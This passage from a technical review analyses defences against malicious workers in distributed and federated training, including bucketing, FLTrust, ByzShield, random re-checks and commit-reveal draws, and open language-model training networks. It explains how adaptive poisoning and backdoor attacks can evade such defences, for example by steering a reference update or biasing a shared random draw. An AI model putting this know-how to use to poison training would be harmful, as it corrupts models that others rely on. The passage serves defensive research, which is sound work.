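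Chance also produces rounds with too many malicious workers. In a round of ten workers, Krum's guarantee covers at most three Byzantine workers, and Bulyan's covers only one. If ten of the 50 workers are malicious, 10 percent of rounds would exceed Krum's limit and about 65 percent would exceed Bulyan's. If all 50 workers took part every time, ten malicious ones would be within both limits. Sampling therefore lowers the average damage but leaves some rounds without the guarantee.

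When the server samples many workers, rounds with few or no malicious ones almost never occur. Mouri and colleagues simulated 50,000 workers, and the server picked 500 each round. If a fifth of all workers are malicious, 95 percent of such rounds include between 83 and 117 of them. XFED still did more damage than the other attacks in almost every case, except when the server used FLTrust.

### Random grouping

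*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2022) starts from a weakness that robust rules have even without an attacker. If 11 honest workers send 1 and 10 send −1, the mean is close to 0, but Krum and both medians return 1. These rules are designed to return a typical update, which may not exist when the workers' data differ.

In bucketing, the server randomly shuffles the updates into groups and averages each group before applying its rule. Only the shuffle is secret. The server draws a new one every round, after the updates have arrived, so an old shuffle is useless to the attacker.

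If each bucket holds s updates, the averages of clean buckets have 1/s of the original variance. But one malicious update corrupts its whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can rise by a factor of s. With 5 Byzantine workers in 25, buckets of two leave at most 5 bad averages out of 13. Buckets of three could leave 5 bad averages out of 9, which is a majority. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend buckets of two.

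The experiment used MNIST with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and an attack called mimic, in which every Byzantine worker copies the same honest worker. The copies give that worker's data too much influence, and no filter can distinguish them from the original. The table shows accuracy when the workers held different data.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 93% | 93% |
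| Krum | 37% | 53% |
| Median | 64% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 79% | 91% |
| Centred clipping | 92% | 93% |

Bucketing helped the three rules that had done badly, but none did better than plain averaging. It also improved nearly all the rules under four other attacks, including the ε attack and A Little Is Enough.

The later tests in *Fixing by Mixing* were less favourable. The table gives accuracy under two of the five attacks. In sign flipping, Byzantine workers reverse the direction of their updates.

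| Rule | A Little Is Enough, alone | With bucketing | Sign flipping, alone | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 45% | 51% | 48% |
| Median | 69% | 56% | 28% | 51% |
| Trimmed mean | 76% | 56% | 27% | 51% |
| Geometric median | 92% | 40% | 58% | 91% |

For every rule, bucketing helped against one of these attacks and hurt against the other. An attacker who knows that the server uses bucketing can choose the attack accordingly, even without knowing the shuffle. Results also varied widely between runs. Under the ε attack, bucketing with the median averaged 43 percent over five runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

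The worked example with honest updates of −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3 shows why the shuffle may not be worth hiding. Suppose the server divides the five updates into two pairs and a single, which it can do in 15 ways, then takes the median of the three bucket averages. If the Byzantine worker sends −10, its bucket always has the lowest average, so the median is the lower of the two clean averages. That is negative in 6 of the 15 groupings, and the average output is 0.17. Without bucketing, the median never falls below 0.5. Knowing the grouping would not help the attacker, because −10 already forces the lowest possible output in every grouping.

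Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found still larger losses with resampling, an earlier version of bucketing that, according to Karimireddy and colleagues, performs identically. On FEMNIST, with a fifth of the workers malicious, resampling raised the trimmed mean's loss under the tailored attack from 24 to 70 points and Krum's loss under Min-Max from 0.1 to 64 points. They attribute these increases to the larger number of malicious updates that reach the rule. Results under the mimic attack may overstate how well bucketing works, because a copy of an honest update does limited harm to the bucket it lands in.

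### Random parameters

The divide-and-conquer defence of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also has one secret random step. In each round the server does the following:

1. It draws a random sample of the model's parameters and looks only at those entries of each update.
2. It finds the direction in which the sampled updates differ most from one another.
3. It scores each update by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
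4. It discards the updates with the highest scores and averages the rest, this time using all their parameters.

The server can repeat the first three steps with new samples and keep only the updates that pass every time, but the published tests used a single sample of 10,000 parameters. The secrecy is a by-product of sampling, which is meant to save computation. The computation needed to analyse all the parameters would grow with the cube of their number.

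In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the defence against an adaptive attacker that knows the whole method and every honest update, but not which parameters were sampled. The attacker searches for the multiple of a harmful vector that gets the largest number of malicious updates accepted. When the workers had similar data and a fifth of them were malicious, the attack reduced accuracy by 6.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.9 on MNIST and 1.8 on Purchase.

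On FEMNIST, where the data differ between workers, the defence depended on a different secret. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost from a starting accuracy of 86.6 percent.

| Attack | Attacker sees all honest updates | Attacker sees only its own workers |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack tailored to another rule | 48.1 | 12.7 |
| Min-Max | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Min-Sum | 79.3 | 11.7 |
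| Adaptive | 78.6 | 10.2 |

The server kept its sample secret in all of these tests, but an attacker who could see the honest updates still caused a loss of almost 80 points. The Min-Sum attack caused this loss without using knowledge of the rule. Hiding the honest updates cut the loss from the adaptive attack by 68 points. Operators who use this defence therefore have more reason to worry about someone intercepting the updates than about someone guessing the sample.

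Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues object that an attacker can imitate random subsampling by drawing its own samples, running the published check on each, and sending the update that does the most harm on average. They offer no experiment to support this, and the evidence is mixed. The defence was tested against an attacker who could have imitated every step, and it failed on FEMNIST but held on the three datasets where workers had similar data.

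Imitation works if one update passes the check under most possible draws. A harmful change spread evenly over a million parameters looks much the same in any sample of 10,000, so the attacker hardly needs to know which sample the server drew. On CIFAR-10 the defence held because the spectral check caught harmful updates in nearly any sample. The objection is a fair warning that randomness may add little protection, but it does not show that the underlying rule is weak. It also applies to MixTailor's own draws from a public pool.

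A change concentrated in very few parameters could be more dangerous. Suppose the model has a million parameters and a malicious worker sends an ordinary update with one enormous entry. A random sample of 10,000 parameters misses that entry 99 percent of the time. The update then looks harmless, and the server includes all of it in the average. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* used the same kind of attack against Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did not try it, because their harmful vectors change nearly all the parameters. The server could probably prevent it by capping each entry. It could also draw 500 such samples, which would lower the chance of missing the entry to 0.7 percent.

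### Private reference data

In FLTrust, the server computes a reference update from a small root dataset of trusted examples. It weights each worker's update by the cosine of its angle to the reference, or by zero if the cosine is negative, and rescales all updates to the reference's length. Zeno, a defence by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, scores each update by its estimated reduction in error on a small sample of the server's data, minus a penalty for the update's length, and averages the updates with the highest scores.

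The server can keep its data secret even if the method is public. Zeno draws a new sample every round, but FLTrust reuses its root dataset throughout training, so a leak would compromise every later round until the server collected new data.

An attacker who knew FLTrust's reference update exactly could push the model sideways, at right angles to the reference, but not straight backwards, because FLTrust gives a backwards update no weight. An update at 45 degrees to the reference gets a weight of 0.71, and 0.71 of its length points sideways, so its weighted sideways push is half the length of the reference, the most that any angle allows. A steady sideways push adds up over many rounds, which may help to explain how PoisonedFL defeated FLTrust on CIFAR-10 without seeing the root dataset.

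Keeping the root dataset secret also gives little protection. If it resembles the workers' data, as it should, a malicious worker can compute a similar reference from its own examples. An unusual root dataset would be harder to imitate but would provide a worse reference. When Mouri and colleagues increased the class bias of the root dataset from 0.1 to 0.7 on Purchase, accuracy dropped from 73.9 to 61.9 percent.

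Mouri and colleagues found FLTrust the most consistent defence in their tests, even with 30 percent of the workers malicious. But they object that its trusted dataset violates a basic principle of federated learning, that the server must not store any client's data. This objection is strong if the dataset comes from the workers, but much weaker if the server's operator collects examples from paid volunteers or public sources. They still recommend FLTrust wherever someone can collect a small trusted dataset, and otherwise suggest Multi-Krum, provided that fewer than a fifth of the workers are malicious.

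Their results show the value of having trusted data. They do not show how much more damage an attacker could do if the data leaked, because none of the attackers in the comparison knew the root dataset.

### Random assignment of work

When one organisation owns all the training data, as in a data centre or a volunteer computing project, the server can give the same task to several workers and compare their answers. Honest workers all return the correct gradient, so the server doesn't have to guess which updates are malicious from the spread of the updates.

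DRACO, an early system of this kind, recovers exactly the result that honest workers would have produced. But it needs 2q + 1 copies of each task to withstand q Byzantine workers, or nine copies for four such workers. DETOX uses fewer copies. It gives every worker in a group the same task, takes a majority vote within each group, and then applies a robust rule to the winning answers. According to *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy), DETOX's guarantees require tasks to be assigned at random, the attacker to control a random set of workers, and fewer than one in 40 workers to be Byzantine.

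The assignment of tasks to workers is hard to keep secret, because the server has to tell each worker what to do. If three workers get each task and vote on the result, two colluding workers can compare their tasks and know that they will win the vote on any task they share. Random assignment makes this rare only if the attacker cannot choose which workers to corrupt after learning the assignment.

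ByzShield limits the damage through the pattern of the assignments instead of keeping them secret. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy assume that the attacker knows every assignment, can corrupt any q workers, and can change which ones it corrupts every round. In one example, the server divides a batch of training data into 25 files and places them in a five-by-five grid. It then overlays three Latin squares, grids in which each of five symbols appears once in every row and column. Each of 15 workers gets the five files that lie under one symbol in one square. Every file goes to three workers, and the squares are chosen so that no two workers share more than one file.

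The table shows the share of files on which malicious workers can win the vote under this pattern and with five groups of three workers. All three workers in each group process the same five files.

| Malicious workers | Groups, attacker picks its workers | ByzShield, attacker picks its workers | Either pattern, random workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 20% | 12% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 15.4% |

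If the malicious workers are chosen at random, the two patterns lose the same share of files on average. If the attacker can choose them, ByzShield loses a much smaller share. After the vote, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the winning gradients to limit the effect of the lost files.

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy report that ByzShield reduced the share of corrupted gradients by more than 36 percent on average compared with the best earlier systems. On CIFAR-10 it had an average accuracy advantage of 20 percent under the most sophisticated attacks. However, processing three copies of every file triples the workers' total computation.

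### Random re-checks

The server can save most of that computation by re-checking only some of the work. Once the workers have sent their answers, it picks a few at random and recomputes them on a machine it trusts. The secret is which answers it picks. A worker cannot learn this before answering, because the server has not chosen yet, and gains nothing by learning it a round later.

Knowing the method and the check rate does not help a worker to evade a check. All it can do is cheat less often. If the server checks each answer with probability c, a worker that cheats k times escapes every check with probability (1 − c)^k:

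| Check rate | 1 cheat | 10 cheats | 60 cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.2% |

At a 5 percent check rate, a worker that cheats in 60 rounds has a chance of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent, of never being checked in a round where it cheats. Repeated attempts therefore make the attacker more likely to be caught, whereas under the Nag Factor they help an attacker against a randomised classifier. MixTailor's objection is also weak here, because the attacker cannot find a false answer that passes most of the checks, however often it simulates them. A re-check compares an answer with the correct one, so it also catches malicious updates that look like honest ones.

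Re-checks are much weaker against an attack that needs only one round, since a single cheat escapes detection 95 percent of the time. An attacker with many workers can also spread the risk of detection among them. If 20 workers cheat three times each, the chance that all of them escape is 4.6 percent, but on average the server catches only about three. The server would have to respond to the first failed check by raising the check rate, or by re-checking earlier rounds and undoing the damage.

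The check also requires that the server can repeat the computation. ByzShield's vote, for example, relies on honest workers returning exactly the same gradient. If their machines round numbers differently, the server has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide changes of that size.

In federated learning, the server cannot repeat the computation because it does not have the worker's data. Even if it could, a malicious worker could pass the check by computing a correct gradient from false data. Most research on Byzantine workers concerns this setting, where the server therefore cannot use the only secret considered here that an attacker can neither imitate nor wait out.

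## Who can keep the secret, and what does secrecy cost?

A server can easily hide its aggregation rule or random draw from everyone else in the training run when a single trusted organisation owns it. Secrecy is harder to justify when the workers are hospitals or banks that want to inspect how the server treats their updates. If there is no server and every participant runs the aggregation code, nobody can hide the rule from them.

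| Setting | Who knows the rule | Who makes the draw | Who can check the aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted server | The server's staff | The server | Only the staff, unless the server discloses more |
| Consortium | Every member that inspects it | Servers that the members appoint | The members, in part |
| No server | Every participant | The participants together | Every participant |

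### One trusted server

Outside researchers cannot design an attack for a rule they do not know, so a secret rule gets less testing. Public testing exposed the weakness of centred clipping, for example. The owner of a secret rule has to find such weaknesses with its own staff, or hire testers and trust them with the secret.

Honest workers cannot check the server either, because they see only the series of new models it produces. The server could promise a robust rule and then use plain averaging to save computing time, or discard one hospital's updates in every round.

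The secret may also leak. Suppose each person who knows the rule has a 1 percent chance of leaking it during training. The chance of a leak is then about 3 percent if three engineers know the rule, and about 18 percent if a consortium shows it to 20 people. After a leak, the server has to switch to another rule. With a randomised rule, if the server makes each draw separately, a leaked draw exposes only one round.

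### Draws that workers can check afterwards

A server can keep its draws secret during each round and still let the workers check them later. It needs a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Computing the code is easy, but finding a text that produces a given code is practically impossible. Publishing the code therefore commits the server to the text without disclosing it. The server could proceed as follows:

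1. Before training, it picks a long random seed for each round and publishes the hash of every seed.
2. In each round, it waits for the updates and then applies a published formula that turns the seed into the number of a rule.
3. After releasing the new model, it discloses the seed. Anyone can hash the seed, compare the result with the published code, and repeat the formula.

The seeds have to be long. If a seed were a number from 1 to 4, an attacker could hash all four numbers and see which code matched.

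This procedure stops the server from changing a draw after it has seen the updates, but the server could still choose seeds that lead to the rules it prefers. To prevent this, the formula can also use a public random number that nobody knows until the updates have been submitted, such as the result of a lottery. This also stops an insider who steals the seeds from predicting the draws.

Workers can check a draw only if they know the pool, so the scheme suits the public pool of Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues better than the secret pool of Zhao and colleagues. A server with a secret pool could publish a hash of its list of rules and disclose the list after training, but the workers would have to wait until then to check any draw.

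A correct draw does not prove that the server applied the rule it drew. To check, someone would have to rerun the rule on all the workers' updates, which the workers may not want to show each other. An independent auditor could do this confidentially. If each worker publishes a hash of its update beforehand, the server cannot pass altered updates to the auditor undetected.

### A consortium that wants to inspect the procedure

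Members of a consortium have good reason to ask which updates the server uses. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten oilfield sites that jointly train a model to recognise network attacks. Even without malicious sites, Multi-Krum accepted 94 percent of updates from the third of the sites with the most typical data, but only 41 percent from the third with the least typical data. The sites it often excluded may have seen rare attacks that the others need to learn about. If the server kept its rule and its decisions secret, these sites might never find out that it was rejecting their updates.

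In the system that Aljumaily and colleagues propose, two servers in separate organisations share the work, for example the oil company's security centre and a contractor. Each site splits every number u in its update into two shares:

u = s₁ + s₂ (mod Q)

Here Q is a very large prime, and the site draws s₁ at random. Each server gets one share, which by itself is a random number and reveals nothing about u. The servers compute a reference update from a small set of trusted data. Together they test that the site's update is at most 3.5 times as long as the reference and does not point too far away from it. The test discloses only one bit per site, which records whether the update was accepted. The servers publish these bits and the sum of the accepted updates.

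Each site also publishes commitments to its shares. Multiplying these commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the shares. For example, multiplying a commitment to 3 by a commitment to 5 gives a commitment to 8. Anyone can therefore multiply the accepted sites' commitments and check the result against the published sum. The check fails if a server left out an accepted update.

The audit does not prove that the servers accepted the right updates. A server that cheats during the secret test can change a decision without leaving a trace. In the published algorithm, the servers post the length limit and the direction of the reference, so a site could repeat the test on its own update but not on anyone else's.

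The rule is public, and the researchers tested it against an attacker who knew the limits and the reference. The attacker sent updates that were almost as long as the limit allowed and pointed as far from the reference as the test allowed. The table gives the macro-F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that counts every type of network traffic equally.

| Method | No attack | Adaptive attack, 3 of 10 sites |
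|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.706 | 0.046 |
| PVBRF-ID | 0.708 | 0.571 |
| PVBRF-ID, accepted updates clipped | 0.697 | 0.641 |
| PVBRF-ID, last aggregate as reference | 0.670 | 0.017 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.693 |

Multi-Krum did best under attack, but the attack was not designed for it. When the servers used the last aggregate as their reference, the attacker gradually steered that reference until the servers rejected 97 percent of honest updates. When the reference came from the trusted data, the attacker also knew it but did far less damage, because it could not influence the reference. Hiding the reference would therefore have been the wrong remedy.

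Publishing the accept bits shows attackers which updates were accepted, which CHAMP has to estimate from the released model. This reveals little when the test is public, since an attacker can calculate the result before sending an update. In the experiment, the servers never rejected the adaptive attacker's updates. Publishing the same bits would reveal much more if the server's rule were secret.

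With verification, the sites and servers exchanged about 19 times as much data as plain averaging needs, or 27 times with an estimate for clipping. These figures are rough because the researchers simulated some of the cryptography. Privacy depends on the two servers not colluding. An attacker who saw whole updates could estimate the mix of traffic at each site with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation was zero for an attacker with one server's shares, but 0.81 with both. Backdoors still passed the test almost every time unless the servers added clipping and other measures.

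### Shared randomness without a server

If the participants all compute the same new model themselves, they must all use the same rule in a given round. They can still keep the draw unpredictable by making it together, after everyone has committed to an update. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, describe a commit-and-reveal procedure based on a method for tossing a coin by telephone:

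1. Each participant i picks a random string of bits, xᵢ, and a long random string, sᵢ.
2. It broadcasts the hash of its identifier, xᵢ and sᵢ together. This is its commitment.
3. Everyone waits until all the commitments have arrived.
4. Each participant reveals xᵢ and sᵢ.
5. Everyone checks that the revealed strings match the commitments.
6. If a participant refuses to reveal its strings, or they do not match, the others exclude it and start again.
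7. Otherwise everyone combines the strings into one result:

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ

The symbol ⊕ means that a bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of participants have a 1 in that position. If three participants reveal 01, 11 and 10, the result is 00, which could stand for the first of four rules. As long as one participant chose its bits at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the others committed to.

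The long string sᵢ stops an attacker from guessing a short xᵢ by hashing every possibility. The identifier stops an attacker from repeating an honest participant's commitment and, later, its strings. Otherwise, the two copies of xᵢ would cancel out, and the honest participant would have no effect on the result.

The weak point is the reveal step, because the last participant to reveal already knows everyone else's bits. It can calculate the result and refuse to reveal its own bits if the outcome is unfavourable. An attacker that has prepared for one of four equally likely rules has a 25 percent chance of getting that rule in one draw, but a 44 percent chance if it can force a second draw when the first picks a different rule.

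Gorbunov and colleagues exclude anyone who refuses, so an attacker who forces a second draw loses one of its participants. They use the draw to decide whose work to re-check, and exclusion solves the problem there because a cheat who refuses in order to avoid a check is excluded just as if it had failed the check. When the draw selects an aggregation rule, the attacker might accept losing one participant to get a second draw, especially for a backdoor that needs only one successful round.

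If most participants are honest, other procedures can make the attacker's influence on the draw negligible. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no procedure can do this when the majority is dishonest. An open network is at particular risk because one person can join under many identities. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore require a newcomer to compute correct gradients for many rounds before its updates count, which limits an attacker's influence to its share of the computing power.

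### Checking the aggregation itself

Gorbunov and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle by assuming that attackers know everything except the honest participants' private keys and the inner workings of the random draw. The aggregation rule is a public form of centred clipping, and each participant applies it to a different part of the model. Participants broadcast hashes of their gradients before the draw, so nobody can replace a false gradient after learning who will be checked.

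A malicious participant could also falsify the part of the aggregate that it computes. The correct result x satisfies an equation:

clip(g₁ − x) + clip(g₂ − x) + … + clip(gₙ − x) = 0

Here gᵢ is the relevant part of participant i's gradient, and clip limits each vector's length to τ. In the worked example with honest updates of −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, suppose the Byzantine worker sends −0.1 and τ is 1. The correct result is then 0.63. If the participant computing it claimed 0 instead, the clipped differences would add up to 1.4 and expose the error.

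In a real model these differences are long vectors, and sending them all to everyone would take too long. After the result is committed by hash, the participants use the shared draw to choose a random direction. Each one broadcasts a single number, its clipped difference measured along that direction, and the numbers must add up to zero. A false result passes only if its error has no component along that direction, which practically never happens. Colluding participants can lie about their numbers, but a re-check may catch them.

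The researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants, seven of them malicious. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. The honest participants usually excluded all of them within 150 steps. With strong clipping and one participant re-checking another's work in each step, the model recovered from every attack except A Little Is Enough. With two checkers, which used an eighth of the total computing power, it recovered from that attack too. Without an attack, accuracy after 25,000 steps was at most 0.6 points lower than with plain averaging.

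These results hold without a secret rule, but they require training data that everyone can read, so the method does not suit hospitals that keep their records private.

### Open training networks

Several groups have since trained language models over the internet. Their published designs mostly keep the choice of checks unpredictable but don't try to hide the rule.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and let anyone with suitable hardware take part. Participants store their updates where all the others can see them, and a validator selects which ones to use in each round. It tests a subset of participants by measuring how much their updates reduce the model's error on small samples of data. Participants get a negative score if their update helps more on random data than on the data assigned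 to them, which discourages copying. The selected updates are scaled to their median length before everyone averages them, so that no single one dominates.

Participants do the averaging themselves, but they depend on the validator to choose fairly. Because the updates are visible, the validator could disclose its random choices after each round so that others could repeat its tests. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre. This score is good evidence that open participation can produce a useful model, but not that the selection would withstand a determined attacker.

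Psyche, another network, uses a program on a public blockchain to supply the random numbers that assign data and choose witnesses, who check that the others are doing their work. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that Psyche's developers compare results from machines given the same data. Honest machines can round differently, so comparing hashes, as Gorbunov and colleagues do, could wrongly flag one of them as dishonest. Nous Research describes practical verification as "still an open problem", and Lidin and colleagues list Psyche's 40-billion-parameter run as open only to approved participants.

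A network can also hide the model from its participants. In *Agora* (2026), each machine handles only part of the model, and no single party holds all the parameters. This should make probing harder, since an attacker like CHAMP needs to run the whole shared model to see whether its backdoor has worked.

### Changing partners

In decentralised federated learning, each participant keeps its own model, which need not match the others, and combines it with the models of a few other participants, called its neighbours. This allows a moving-target defence, in which participants change neighbours during training.

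*Voyager* (2023) describes such a defence. Each participant measures the cosine similarity between its own model and each model it receives. If a model looks suspicious, the participant searches its neighbours' neighbours for participants with a good reputation, which also depends on similarity. It then connects to them and combines the models with Krum. The table shows the average similarities and the threshold chosen for each dataset.

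| Models compared | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Honest and trained on wrong labels | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Honest and altered with noise | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

According to the description, the search starts when the similarity is above the threshold, but these figures make sense only if it starts when the similarity is below the threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold barely separates models trained on wrong labels from honest ones.

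The tests used ten participants with similar data and lasted ten rounds. Krum and the trimmed mean failed when more than half of the participants were malicious, while Voyager still worked at 60 percent. Voyager sent about 50 percent more data than Krum when each participant had two neighbours. It can withstand a malicious majority because each honest participant uses its own model as the reference and looks for similar models. Voyager's changes follow a fixed procedure, so this success does not depend on surprising the attacker.

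*Leveraging MTD to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized FL with Non-IID Data* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to participants whose data differ. Each participant also uses its own validation data to measure how badly each received model performs. It clusters these scores and treats more than one group as a sign of an attack. It then drops neighbours whose scores fall on the worse side of the boundary between groups and looks for better ones. In the reactive mode it changes neighbours only after such a sign, while in the proactive mode it reconsiders them every round.

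Participants can also switch at random among plain averaging, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. Each participant has its own model, so it can make this choice privately, without shared randomness.

All four fixed rules had F1 scores below 0.2 when ten participants were all connected at the start and 70 percent of them trained on wrong labels. Changing neighbours kept the scores above 0.9 on MNIST, 0.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.7 on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging scored only 0.58 on CIFAR-10 even without an attack, so part of the gain is unrelated to security. Feng and colleagues explain that participants do better when they combine their models with similar ones. In a test with 20 participants, 30 percent of them malicious, the CIFAR-10 score was about 0.5.

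Switching rules alone did no better than the fixed rules. Backdoors succeeded more often as the number of malicious participants grew, even when participants changed both rules and neighbours, because backdoored models had reputation scores close to those of honest ones.

The attackers in these two studies did not adapt to the defence. They trained on wrong labels, added noise or planted a standard backdoor, and Feng and colleagues leave optimised attacks to future work. An attacker who knew Voyager's similarity threshold of 0.5 could send a model just similar enough to an honest one to avoid suspicion. The part of that model at right angles to the honest one can still be 87 percent of its length. Malicious participants could also recommend each other as neighbours. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) considers attackers who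 lie about their connections, but the models they send contain only random noise.

The tests also reveal little about switching rules at random, because noise and wrong labels are not tailored to any rule.
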